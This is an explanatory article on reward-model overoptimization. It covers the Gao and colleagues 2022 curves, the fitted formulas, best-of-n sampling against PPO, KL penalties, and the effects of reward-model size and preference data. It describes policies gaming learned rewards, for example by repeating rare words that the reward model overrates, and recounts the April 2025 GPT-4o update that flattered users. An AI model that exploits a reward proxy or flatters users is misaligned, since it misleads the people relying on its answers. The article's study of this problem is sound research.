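# Reward-Model Overoptimization Curves: What They Show About Learned Proxies Under Optimization

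## What does it mean to overoptimize a reward model?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, an estimate of how much people would like the answer. Chatbot developers use that number to train the language model that writes the answers, or to pick the best of several answers it has written. Overoptimization happens when they optimize for the number so much that the answers get worse even as their scores keep rising. Since 2022, researchers have measured this effect by plotting answer quality against the amount of optimization, and the curve usually rises, flattens and then falls.

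### Why developers train reward models

Training a language model on a score requires a score for every answer the model tries, and people cannot supply that many. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Its designers would like to reward it by how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours on each training example, so they use something easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of an online course on training from human feedback, puts a typical contract for human judgments of text at about $500,000, and buyers discard much of the first batches. A reward model lets developers pay for the judgments once and then score millions of answers that nobody has looked at. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang,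 Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to use one, which is that people's preferences are noisy and hard to observe.

The judgments are usually preference comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert gives the example of two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. One names and explains Rayleigh scattering, the other trails off into "basically just physics", and the annotator marks the one that names the cause.

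To turn many such labels into scores, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score $r$ and ties the scores to the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The reward model is normally a language model with an extra output that produces the score. Training adjusts its weights so that the formula assigns as much probability as possible to the annotators' labels. With scores of 2 and 1, a label for A produces a small penalty (0.31, the negative logarithm of 0.73), and a label for B produces a much larger one (1.31), which pushes the scores closer together or reverses them.

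Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a reward model which overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them all correctly, so picking its top-scoring answer does no damage. Errors matter when they favour some answers over others. The labels also constrain the scores only for answers fairly similar to those annotators compared, and for anything else the network is extrapolating.

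### Two ways of optimizing against the score

The policy is the language model being optimized, and the base policy is that model before optimization. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which does not change the policy. Developers draw n answers to a prompt from the base policy, score them with the reward model, and keep the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often one called proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Then the cycle repeats. Because each round starts from the policy that the last round produced, the process can arrive at answers that the base policy would practically never have given. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base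 policy $\pi_0$, and maximize

$$\text{average score} - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving.

KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single prompt, one takes each possible answer, multiplies its new probability by the natural logarithm of the new probability over the old, and adds up the results. Suppose the base policy gives answer A and answer B half the time each, and the optimized policy gives A 90% of the time. Then

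$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37$$

in units called nats. If the policy does not change, the KL is zero. If the base policy had given A only 1% of the time, reaching 90% would have taken about 3.8 nats, ten times as much. Making a rare answer common is expensive.

KL is a reasonable measure of how much optimization has taken place, partly because it puts different settings of a method on one axis. For example, best-of-n sampling has a KL of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ (an upper limit if answers can tie for the top score), which is 0.19 nats for n = 2 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. KL also limits how much optimization can achieve. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) consider a simplified setting where the true values of answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the base policy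 picks among them without regard to value. They prove that no policy within K nats of the base policy can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on average, so the gain is at most one standard deviation at half a nat and two at two nats. This limit is one reason to plot curves against the square root of KL, written d.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the paper that started this line of measurement, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) warn against using KL to compare optimization methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without affecting score or quality, and a tiny, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

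### Goodhart's law and the shape of the curve

The concern that optimizing a score can make it unreliable is older than language models. Writing about British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people rely on them for control. Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Amodei and colleagues illustrate it with a cleaning robot. The robot's success ordinarily correlates with how much bleach it uses, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain.

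The proxy reward is the score that the policy is optimized against, and the gold reward is the score that an experimenter treats as true quality. In the 2022 experiment, a larger fixed reward model stood in for people and supplied the gold reward. Overoptimization is the regime in which more optimization raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward. Typically, both rewards first rise together from the base policy's level, but the proxy reward soon rises faster. The gold reward then levels off, peaks and begins to fall, while the proxy reward keeps rising. A gap between the two is not enough to show overoptimization, because the proxy reward exceeds the gold reward even in the early part of the curve, where the policy is still getting better.

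A toy case shows how selection can make real quality rise and then fall. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) sets up a prompt with three possible answers. The base policy gives a good answer 49% of the time, a weaker one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. The proxy reward is 60% real quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, and the bad answer has enough of that feature to score highest of the three. In ordinary samples the proxy still correlates with quality, because the good answer outscores the weaker one and the bad one rarely appears.

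With best-of-n sampling, the good answer is selected 49% of the time at n = 1 and 88% at n = 5. But the bad answer wins whenever it is drawn, which becomes more likely as n grows. The good answer's share falls to 82% at n = 10 and 13% at n = 100, even though the proxy reward rises at every step.

Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an overoptimized model really does get better at scoring highly, but a higher score no longer means it is closer to the goal. More prompts would not fix the toy policy above.

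Not every imperfect proxy produces a hump. Wahi, drawing on earlier theoretical work, lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery as other possible shapes. The shape depends on how the proxy's errors line up with the answers that optimization favours.

Something like the downward part of the curve has happened in a commercial product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the offline tests looked good, but the updated model would validate almost anything, including a user's claim to be both "god" and a "prophet". OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. The episode is only an illustration of the problem, since nobody plotted a curve.

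### Two readings of the fall

The bad answer in the toy case wins because of a flaw in the score. There are two quite different accounts of such flaws in real reward models, one of which comes from research on image recognition.

An adversarial example is an input, found by search, that a model gets badly wrong but a person would not. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) compares such inputs to optical illusions for machines. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They calculated which direction of change in each pixel would most increase the classifier's error, then shifted each pixel that way by about the smallest amount an ordinary image file can record. The altered picture looked the same to a person. The classifier labelled the original a panda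 with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology review that reprints the image.

On an adversarial reading of the curves, optimizing a policy against a reward model similarly finds particular answers that the reward model scores wildly wrong, though any reader would see the problem at once. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare words or word fragments because a quirk of reward-model training gave those a high score.

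On the ordinary-error reading, the reward model is a decent measure of quality that stops tracking it when selection is strong. Suppose that longer and more confident answers are generally better and that the reward model has learned this. Mild selection then picks out good answers, but strong selection picks out answers that are longer and more confident than is useful to the reader. This explanation doesn't require the reward model to have a bizarre blind spot.

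In 2016, Amodei and colleagues warned that learned rewards may be vulnerable to adversarial counterexamples and, separately, that the correlation between a proxy and its goal may break down under strong optimization. Gao and colleagues sorted their results by a published list of four Goodhart effects and attributed most of the fall they saw to the reward model failing on answers unlike its training data. This doesn't rule out adversarial examples, which are also unlike the training data. Either problem can arise from keeping whatever scores highest, even if the policy doesn't understand the reward model or intend to cheat it.

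The readings overlap, and the toy case fits either. They differ in what one should expect when developers change the reward model, the data or the optimizer.

If ordinary error causes the fall in gold reward, a larger reward model that predicts preferences more accurately leaves less error to select on, so the gold reward should peak later and higher. Image classifiers give some reason to doubt that accuracy helps against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a kind of network that misread fewer than 1% of ordinary handwritten digits but 89.4% of adversarially altered ones. The same altered images often fooled networks with other designs and other training data. Pretraining and averaging several models, which usually make networks more reliable, did not help much. They explained that imperceptible changes to a great many pixels can add up to a large change in the output.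 If reward models have the same weakness, a larger one could score better on held-out comparisons while its gold reward still starts to fall at much the same point.

On the adversarial reading, the source of additional preference data matters more than the amount. Two random draws from the toy base policy include the bad answer about 4% of the time, so a few thousand comparisons would expose it. The same number would almost certainly miss an exploit that the base policy produces once in a million answers, and the labels that help would be those on the exploits themselves. Goodfellow and colleagues did the equivalent for images when they trained on adversarial examples, which cut the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. If the cause is ordinary error, more comparisons from much the same source should keep helping.

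The two readings probably differ most in what they predict for stronger optimizers. If the errors are ordinary, the damage depends mainly on how hard one selects, and a clever search should do roughly as much harm as a crude one that has raised the proxy reward equally far. On the adversarial reading, a better search finds worse errors. OpenAI reported in 2017 that even the specialized defences for image classifiers failed once the attacker had more computing power. The answer also matters most to developers here, because they can find the peak for a given reward model and stop short of it if the errors are ordinary, but if they are adversarial, a stopping point that was safe with one optimizer may not be safe with the next.

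## How were the 2022 curves measured, and what shape do they have?

To stop before the peak, a developer has to find it, which requires measuring true quality at many points along the curve. Human judgments are too expensive for this, because fitting a formula takes many points, and each point needs a great many labels to detect the small differences in quality between neighbouring points. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model in place of people.

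### A large model in place of people

The gold model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. OpenAI had already built it for InstructGPT, an early model designed to follow written instructions.

The base policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 series, which the researchers had fine-tuned on answers written by people. It produced pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the researchers labelled the answer that the gold model scored higher as preferred. They trained the proxy reward models on 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons and held back the rest for testing.

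The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers left out two smaller ones because they did barely better than chance and didn't fit the trend. They trained each proxy only on which answer won each pair, not on the gold scores, just as reward models are trained on human annotators' choices. They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. They set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all the PPO runs.

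The labels were cleaner than human ones because the answer with the higher gold score always won, whether its lead was 0.01 or 3. Gao and colleagues had also tried drawing labels at random, so that the better answer was only more likely to win, and found the results noisier. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues reran the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, using both deterministic labels and random ones drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula. The two methods gave different labels in 33.6% of cases.

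Only differences between scores matter, so Gao and colleagues shifted every model's scores to make the base policy average zero. They also divided the gold scores by their standard deviation, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the base policy's average score.

The proxies also gave poorly calibrated probabilities, because they were trained on deterministic labels, which don't show how confident the gold model was. To correct this, the researchers multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen to bring its predicted probabilities as close as possible to the gold model's on held-out comparisons. They rescaled the scores after the experiments, which can't have affected best-of-n sampling because it uses only the ranking of the answers, and they thought it unlikely to matter for PPO.

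A serious drawback of using a gold model in place of people is that it resembles the proxies. The gold model and the proxies were all GPT-3 networks, and the largest proxy was half the size of the gold model. If both overrate long answers, the experiment records no error. In the 2023 conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues added that the method can therefore give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model. The setup also leaves out any difference between what people label as better and what they actually want. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball.

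### How far the policy has moved

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward on the vertical axis and KL divergence from the base policy on the horizontal axis. When a reader of their forum post asked why they used KL, they replied that earlier work had measured optimization this way, and that KL also puts a hard limit on how much the policy's output probabilities can change.

With best-of-n sampling, both axes take little compute to calculate. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post by two of the same researchers, describes how to use one large pool of answers for every n instead of running the procedure separately each time. The method sorts the answers by proxy reward and works out how often each would win if n of them were picked at random. For example, a pool of four answers contains six pairs. The top answer wins three of those pairs, the second wins two, the third wins one and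 the last wins none. The best-of-2 estimate is therefore half the top answer's gold reward, plus a third of the second's, plus a sixth of the third's.

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling follows from a short calculation. Let u be the share of the base policy's answers that a given answer beats on proxy reward. For ordinary draws, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n of them do, which has probability $u^n$. Best-of-n sampling therefore makes an answer at position u more likely by a factor of $n u^{n-1}$, the derivative of $u^n$. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the answers selected gives

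$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Best-of-n sampling reaches a KL divergence of 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and only about 10 nats at n = 60,000. Each additional nat takes nearly three times as many answers, so the method can apply only a modest amount of optimization.

Gao and colleagues treated the formula as exact, as most papers did at the time, but it is only an upper bound. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample. Suppose the base policy has only two possible answers, equally likely, and the reward model prefers one of them. However large n is, the selected policy is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the base policy, because the most it can do is give the preferred answer every time. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing as n increases.

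The error comes from repeated answers. If the most likely answer to a prompt has probability δ, Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n−1)δ. At n = 1,000, that guarantees an error below 0.01 nats if no single answer has a probability above about five in a billion. Answers of several sentences usually meet this condition easily, but one-word answers don't. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the same bound under weaker assumptions and shows that it is exact when there are infinitely many possible answers and no two share a score. The 2022 best-of-n curves are therefore probably stretched slightly to the right, mostly at large n and because of prompts with short answers. Aouad and colleagues still plotted against the formula in 2026, with n up to 8,192.

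PPO has no such formula, so researchers have to estimate the KL from answers that the policy writes during training.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives a second reason to plot the curves against d, besides the limit on average gains. Take a base policy that gives a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time. If training raises the good answer's share to 60%, the KL from the base policy is 0.020 nats. At 70%, it is 0.082 nats. Doubling the shift doubles the gain in quality but roughly quadruples the KL. Because d is the square root of the KL, reward should rise linearly with d for small changes. Bai and colleagues saw an approximately linear rise in the reward model's score in their own training runs.

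### The two formulas

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward R followed a different simple formula for each optimization method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

RL here means reinforcement learning with PPO. The coefficients α and β are fitted to each curve and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how steeply quality rises and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The researchers connected the coefficients to different kinds of Goodhart effect, and found that β shrinks smoothly as the reward model gets larger.

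The best-of-n formula is a parabola. Its slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \text{where} \qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

With made-up coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve peaks at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or a best-of-n sample of about 1,400 answers. The gold reward there is 1.25, so the average answer is 1.25 standard deviations better than the base policy's. The curve then falls as steeply as it rose, and the policy returns to its starting quality at d = 5. Reaching that point, 25 nats away, would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, so in this example best-of-n sampling could show only the beginning of the fall.

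The caption to the paper's graph of predicted maximum scores mistakenly gives the maximum as α/2β, which is the distance at which the peak occurs. With the coefficients above, this formula would give a maximum score of 2.5, twice the correct value. The same caption appears in the conference version.

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β ln d, and the peak is at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad \text{where} \qquad R = \beta d$$

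With α = 1 and β = 0.4, again made up, the gold reward peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5, or about 20 nats. It then declines more slowly than the parabola, returning to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance, whereas the parabola does so at twice the peak distance.

The exponential makes the position of this peak hard to predict. If β were 0.36 instead of 0.4, or 10% lower, the peak would move from 20 nats to 35. The same change in the best-of-n example moves the peak only from 6.25 nats to 7.7. A developer who used the reinforcement learning formula to decide when to stop training would therefore need quite accurate coefficients. Still, a miss of this size would lower the gold reward only a little, because the curve is fairly flat around the peak. With β = 0.4, a policy trained to 35 nats would have a gold reward of about 1.71, compared with 1.79 at the peak.

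### How well the formulas hold up

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying various shapes and keeping the ones that fitted, without a theory to derive them from. This method can easily produce a formula that describes only the data already collected. For best-of-n sampling, they tested the formula on new data. They chose the parabola using results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted new results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, well.

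How strongly this prediction supports the parabola depends on the curve. Going from 6 nats to 10 extends the d axis by only 30%, so if a curve is close to its peak at 6 nats, as in the example above, almost any smooth formula would predict something similar at 10. The test is much harder when the reward model is worse and β is larger. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, the parabola peaks at 2.8 nats, then falls to 0.66 by 5.9 nats and 0.16 by 10 nats. A formula in which quality levelled off after 5.9 nats would give a much higher value at 10. Since the study included proxies of very different sizes, the successful prediction is good evidence for the parabola in the range that best-of-n sampling can reach.

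The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. Gao and colleagues fitted it to the early part of each curve, extended it, and compared it with the rest, but unlike with best-of-n, they don't describe this as an advance prediction.

The formula is also wrong near the origin, so it can't be the true law. As d approaches zero, −ln d grows without limit, so the formula implies that the first tiny step away from the base policy improves quality at an infinite rate. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that this can't be right. Mroueh proves that the average gain is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma d$ whenever the base policy's scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. If the scores are normally distributed, that limit is about 1.4 units of gold reward per unit of d after the rescaling. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reinforcement learning formula exceeds this limit below d =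 0.36, or 0.13 nats, so the error affects only the very beginning of the curve.

The researchers tried to remove the logarithmic formula's infinite slope at the origin by replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), but the resulting curves extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power law, $d(\alpha - \beta d^{\gamma})$, which needs a third coefficient, and the best fits had a small γ. A power law with a small γ is nearly the same as the logarithmic formula, while γ = 1 gives the best-of-n parabola. The two formulas can therefore be seen as members of a single family, with quality falling more gently under reinforcement learning.

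Later data have not settled which formula in this family is right. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted the logarithmic formula to policies trained on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. It had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the logarithm, so their curves don't distinguish between those two shapes.

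The formulas cover only the gold reward. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, although its curve looks simpler, rising in nearly a straight line. A straight line fitted badly because the best-of-n curve bends slightly, and extrapolations from lower KL were systematically too low for both methods. The formulas therefore give roughly the d at which the gold reward peaks, but anyone who can see only the proxy reward can't use them to predict its value at that point.

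The smooth curves are also averages over many prompts, and single prompts behave much less regularly. The paper gives the answers that best-of-n sampling picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a 12-million-parameter proxy:

| n | Answer selected | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
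| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward never drops, because the top scorer is always kept as the pool grows. The gold reward rises, falls and rises again. A person would say that the best answer appeared at n = 10 and that every later one is wrong, which would make this prompt a clear case of overoptimization. But the gold model scores the pothole slightly above the sponge, so the gold reward is highest at the end. This is only one riddle, and the curves average over many prompts, but it illustrates why a decline in gold reward is not quite the same as a decline in what people would think of the answers.

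### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n sampling

PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling, and its rise and fall in gold reward take place much further from the base policy. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how the methods search. The KL of best-of-n sampling grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO builds on its own previous steps, and without a penalty its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

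Plotting gold reward against proxy reward instead made PPO and best-of-n sampling look much more alike. Early in training, PPO still had the larger proxy-gold gap, meaning it needed a bigger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher than that of best-of-n sampling.

An earlier experiment with human judges is consistent with this. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared best-of-n and PPO on writing summaries. When the two policies had the same average reward-model score, people rated their summaries as similar in quality, although the PPO policy had a larger KL divergence from the starting policy. The paper states this result but doesn't show the data.

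PPO seems to use more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same proxy reward partly because it makes changes unrelated to the reward, as Gao and colleagues warned. Suppose the base policy begins half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and during training it drifts into always using "Sure". The drift adds 0.69 nats of KL and improves nothing. Best-of-n sampling avoids most such changes because only an answer's proxy reward affects its chance of selection. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove for a simplified setting that, as answers get longer and n grows with them, best-of-n comes close to the best policy possible at the same KL. If this carries over to real language models, no method can do much better than best-of-n at the same KL, and a method that uses several times as much KL for the same proxy reward is using most of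 it on changes that don't raise that reward.

A policy can also have a small KL despite changing a lot on some prompts, because the KL is an average over prompts. If it moves 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand and doesn't change on the others, its average KL is only 0.01 nats, but its answers to those few prompts might have become terrible.

KL still gives clean and consistent curves within one method, but between methods, in the words of OpenAI's 2022 post, "not all nats are equal". According to the post, reinforcement learning had typically reached about 10 nats in settings such as summarization before true quality began to fall. That is not a safe limit for best-of-n sampling, which peaks at a smaller KL than PPO in the 2022 curves and so could be well into its decline by 10 nats.

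The agreement on the proxy-reward axis is roughly what we would expect if the fall came from ordinary error. If it came from rare exploits, we would expect PPO to do worse, since it can move further from what the base policy writes, but PPO reached a higher peak. This is only moderate evidence for ordinary error, because best-of-n sampling and PPO are both weak attacks. Unlike the attacks on image classifiers, they use only the score and not the network's internal gradients.

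### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the usual KL penalty prevents overoptimization. They used a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each, and varied the penalty coefficient λ between runs.

With a larger penalty coefficient λ, both the KL and the gold reward levelled off earlier in training. But at any given KL, the gold reward was the same with the penalty as without it. A penalized run ended at a point the unpenalized run had already passed through, so the effect was much like stopping the unpenalized run early.

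Penalized policies reached a higher proxy reward at the same KL, as one would expect if the penalty discourages drift that doesn't raise the proxy reward. They did not reach a higher gold reward, so the penalty widened the proxy-gold gap, and the researchers left it out of their other experiments. A developer watching only the proxy reward and the KL would have concluded that the penalty was a clear improvement.

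The penalty can still be useful in practice, because a run that settles at some distance from the base policy is easier to manage than one that must be stopped at the right moment. But the penalty did not raise the peak in these runs, and choosing λ well requires the same knowledge as choosing when to stop.

This result may not generalize far. PPO already limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, which also slows its movement away from the base policy. Gao and colleagues noted that this built-in limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty and said they did not know why. They mostly kept PPO's default settings and warned that the penalty result in particular could be sensitive to them.

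## Do larger reward models or more preference data prevent the fall?

Larger reward models and more preference comparisons both let the gold reward climb higher before it falls. The improvement comes slowly, though, and neither has removed the gap between proxy and gold reward. The KL penalty did not raise the peak of the gold reward in the 2022 runs.

### Larger reward models

Gao and colleagues kept the policy and the amount of training data fixed, and fitted their formulas to the gold-reward curves of proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. For best-of-n sampling, α and β each changed by a roughly constant amount with every tenfold increase in parameters. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit every proxy, and only β changed, shrinking as the proxies grew.

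In the best-of-n parabola, halving β doubles both the distance and the height of the peak if α stays the same. The reinforcement learning formula, whose peak depends exponentially on α/β, is far more sensitive. With α = 1 and three made-up values of β:

| β | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 0.3 | 106 | 3.09 |

At d = 1, however, the formula gives a gold reward of α regardless of β. Proxies of every size would do about equally well there, so a developer who optimizes lightly would gain little from a larger one.

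Extrapolating the trend in the table to larger reward models would be a mistake. If each tenfold increase in size reduced β by the same amount, β would reach zero at some finite size, and the formula would no longer have a peak. The measured trend covers only three orders of magnitude, and some of the apparent gain may come from the larger proxies resembling the gold model more closely.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested the effect of reward-model size again, this time on creative writing. Each reward model was a judge, a language model that reads two stories and writes a verdict on which is better. A policy with 4 billion parameters wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge picked one, and training made the chosen story more probable. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit users' votes. The researchers used its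 verdicts to give each policy an Elo rating, as in chess, at each stage of training.

When the judge gave its verdict directly, the policy's gold rating peaked at 1488 with a judge of 4 billion parameters, 1549 with 8 billion and 1719 with 14 billion. The 170-point gap between the last two means that the gold model would rate the stronger policy's story higher about 73% of the time, so enlarging a reward model can help even when it is already bigger than the policy. Results were less regular when the judge wrote out its reasoning first, and the policy trained with 8 billion parameters peaked slightly higher (1507) than the one trained with 14 billion (1451).

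The gold ratings are somewhat suspect because all the judges come from one model family, Qwen3. In the run with a 4-billion-parameter direct judge, 94% of the policy's stories opened with the same line at the stage the gold model rated highest.

Across reward models from different developers, size doesn't reliably predict performance. *RM-R1* (2025) notes that in two open families, InternLM2 and Skywork, the versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat those with 20 or 27 billion. *HARVE* (2026) paired good answers with answers altered to exploit reward models, and tested eight open models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. The models preferred the good answer 68% to 84% of the time, and the one with 20 billion parameters did worse than one with 3 billion on most kinds of alteration. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in training data.

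Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *WorldPM*. They trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on the same 15 million comparisons, built from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. On test pairs where the worse answer was well written but contained a planted error or missed the question, the loss fell steadily with more data and larger models. On tests of subjective preference, it showed no trend. They suggest that the weaknesses policies exploit may come from too little training data. But the test pairs came from existing benchmarks whose designers chose the flaws, and an optimizer may find different ones.

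### More preference data

When varying the amount of data, Gao and colleagues mostly used a proxy with 12 million parameters, though for best-of-n they tried every combination of proxy size and data amount. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes did barely better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. Above that, every proxy improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not need much less data to pass this threshold, but the researchers warned that this result contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and might be specific to their setup.

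A threshold like this could mean that training was too short, since fewer comparisons also mean fewer weight updates. To check, the researchers trained some proxies for four passes over the same comparisons and others for one pass over four times as many. They measured the validation loss, the average penalty on held-out comparisons, which is ln 2, or 0.693, for a model that scores all answers equally.

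| Training | Validation loss | Improvement on chance |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,000 comparisons | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| Four passes over the same 2,000 | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| One pass over 8,000 comparisons | 0.655 | 0.038 |

The repeated passes did not change the gold reward after optimization, whereas the new comparisons raised it substantially. The small proxies lacked information about which answers are better.

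Data also mattered more than size in an early fit by Anthropic researchers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the accuracy of their reward models on comparisons about helpfulness as

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. Multiplying the data by ten was worth about twice as much as multiplying the parameters by ten. The formula did not carry over to a dataset about summaries, where behaviour changed sharply between models of a few hundred million parameters and models of a few billion.

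Accuracy is only an indirect sign of how a reward model will hold up under optimization. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured the effect of data on the optimized answers themselves. They put the proxy and gold rewards on a common scale and calculated what share of the rise in proxy reward had no matching rise in gold reward. If the proxy reward rises by 1 and the gold reward by 0.58, that share is 0.42. For best-of-64 sampling, which has a KL of about 3.2 nats, the results were:

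| Comparisons used to train the proxy | Share of proxy gain without gold gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.42 |
| 20,000 | 0.25 |
| 80,000 | 0.17 |

These are averages over nine pairings of three policies with three proxy families, and the three policies gave similar figures. The gold reward was the average of two reward models from different families, which reduces but does not remove the resemblance problem in the 2022 study. Using sixteen times as much data cut the unsupported share by more than half. The experiment therefore shows that more data narrows the proxy-gold gap, but it does not show whether more data delays the fall, because the gold reward did not fall in these best-of-n runs, which went up to n = 256.

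A better starting network can replace a lot of data. The Qwen proxy needed only 3,000 comparisons to match the accuracy that the Llama proxy reached with 20,000, though it was also larger, with 1.7 billion parameters compared with about 1 billion.

The choice of preference data matters as well as the amount. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) pooled nearly all the popular open preference datasets, and the resulting reward model was worse than the one trained on its own curated mixture. Adding new comparisons between answers from the partly optimized policy also helps, although in simulations for *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

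### Does equal accuracy mean equal robustness?

Larger reward models and more preference data both lower validation loss. Gao and colleagues guessed that two proxies with the same loss might hold up equally well under optimization, whether they reached it through size or data. They plotted loss against gold reward at n = 1,000 and found what they called weak evidence for this. If it were true, a developer could predict a reward model's robustness from its loss on held-out comparisons, without first optimizing against it.

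Later results are less encouraging. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges were more accurate than direct judges at every size, yet in seven of eight matched settings the policy trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak. They also found that an early checkpoint of one reasoning judge, which agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of test pairs, trained a better policy than a later checkpoint that agreed on 82.3%.

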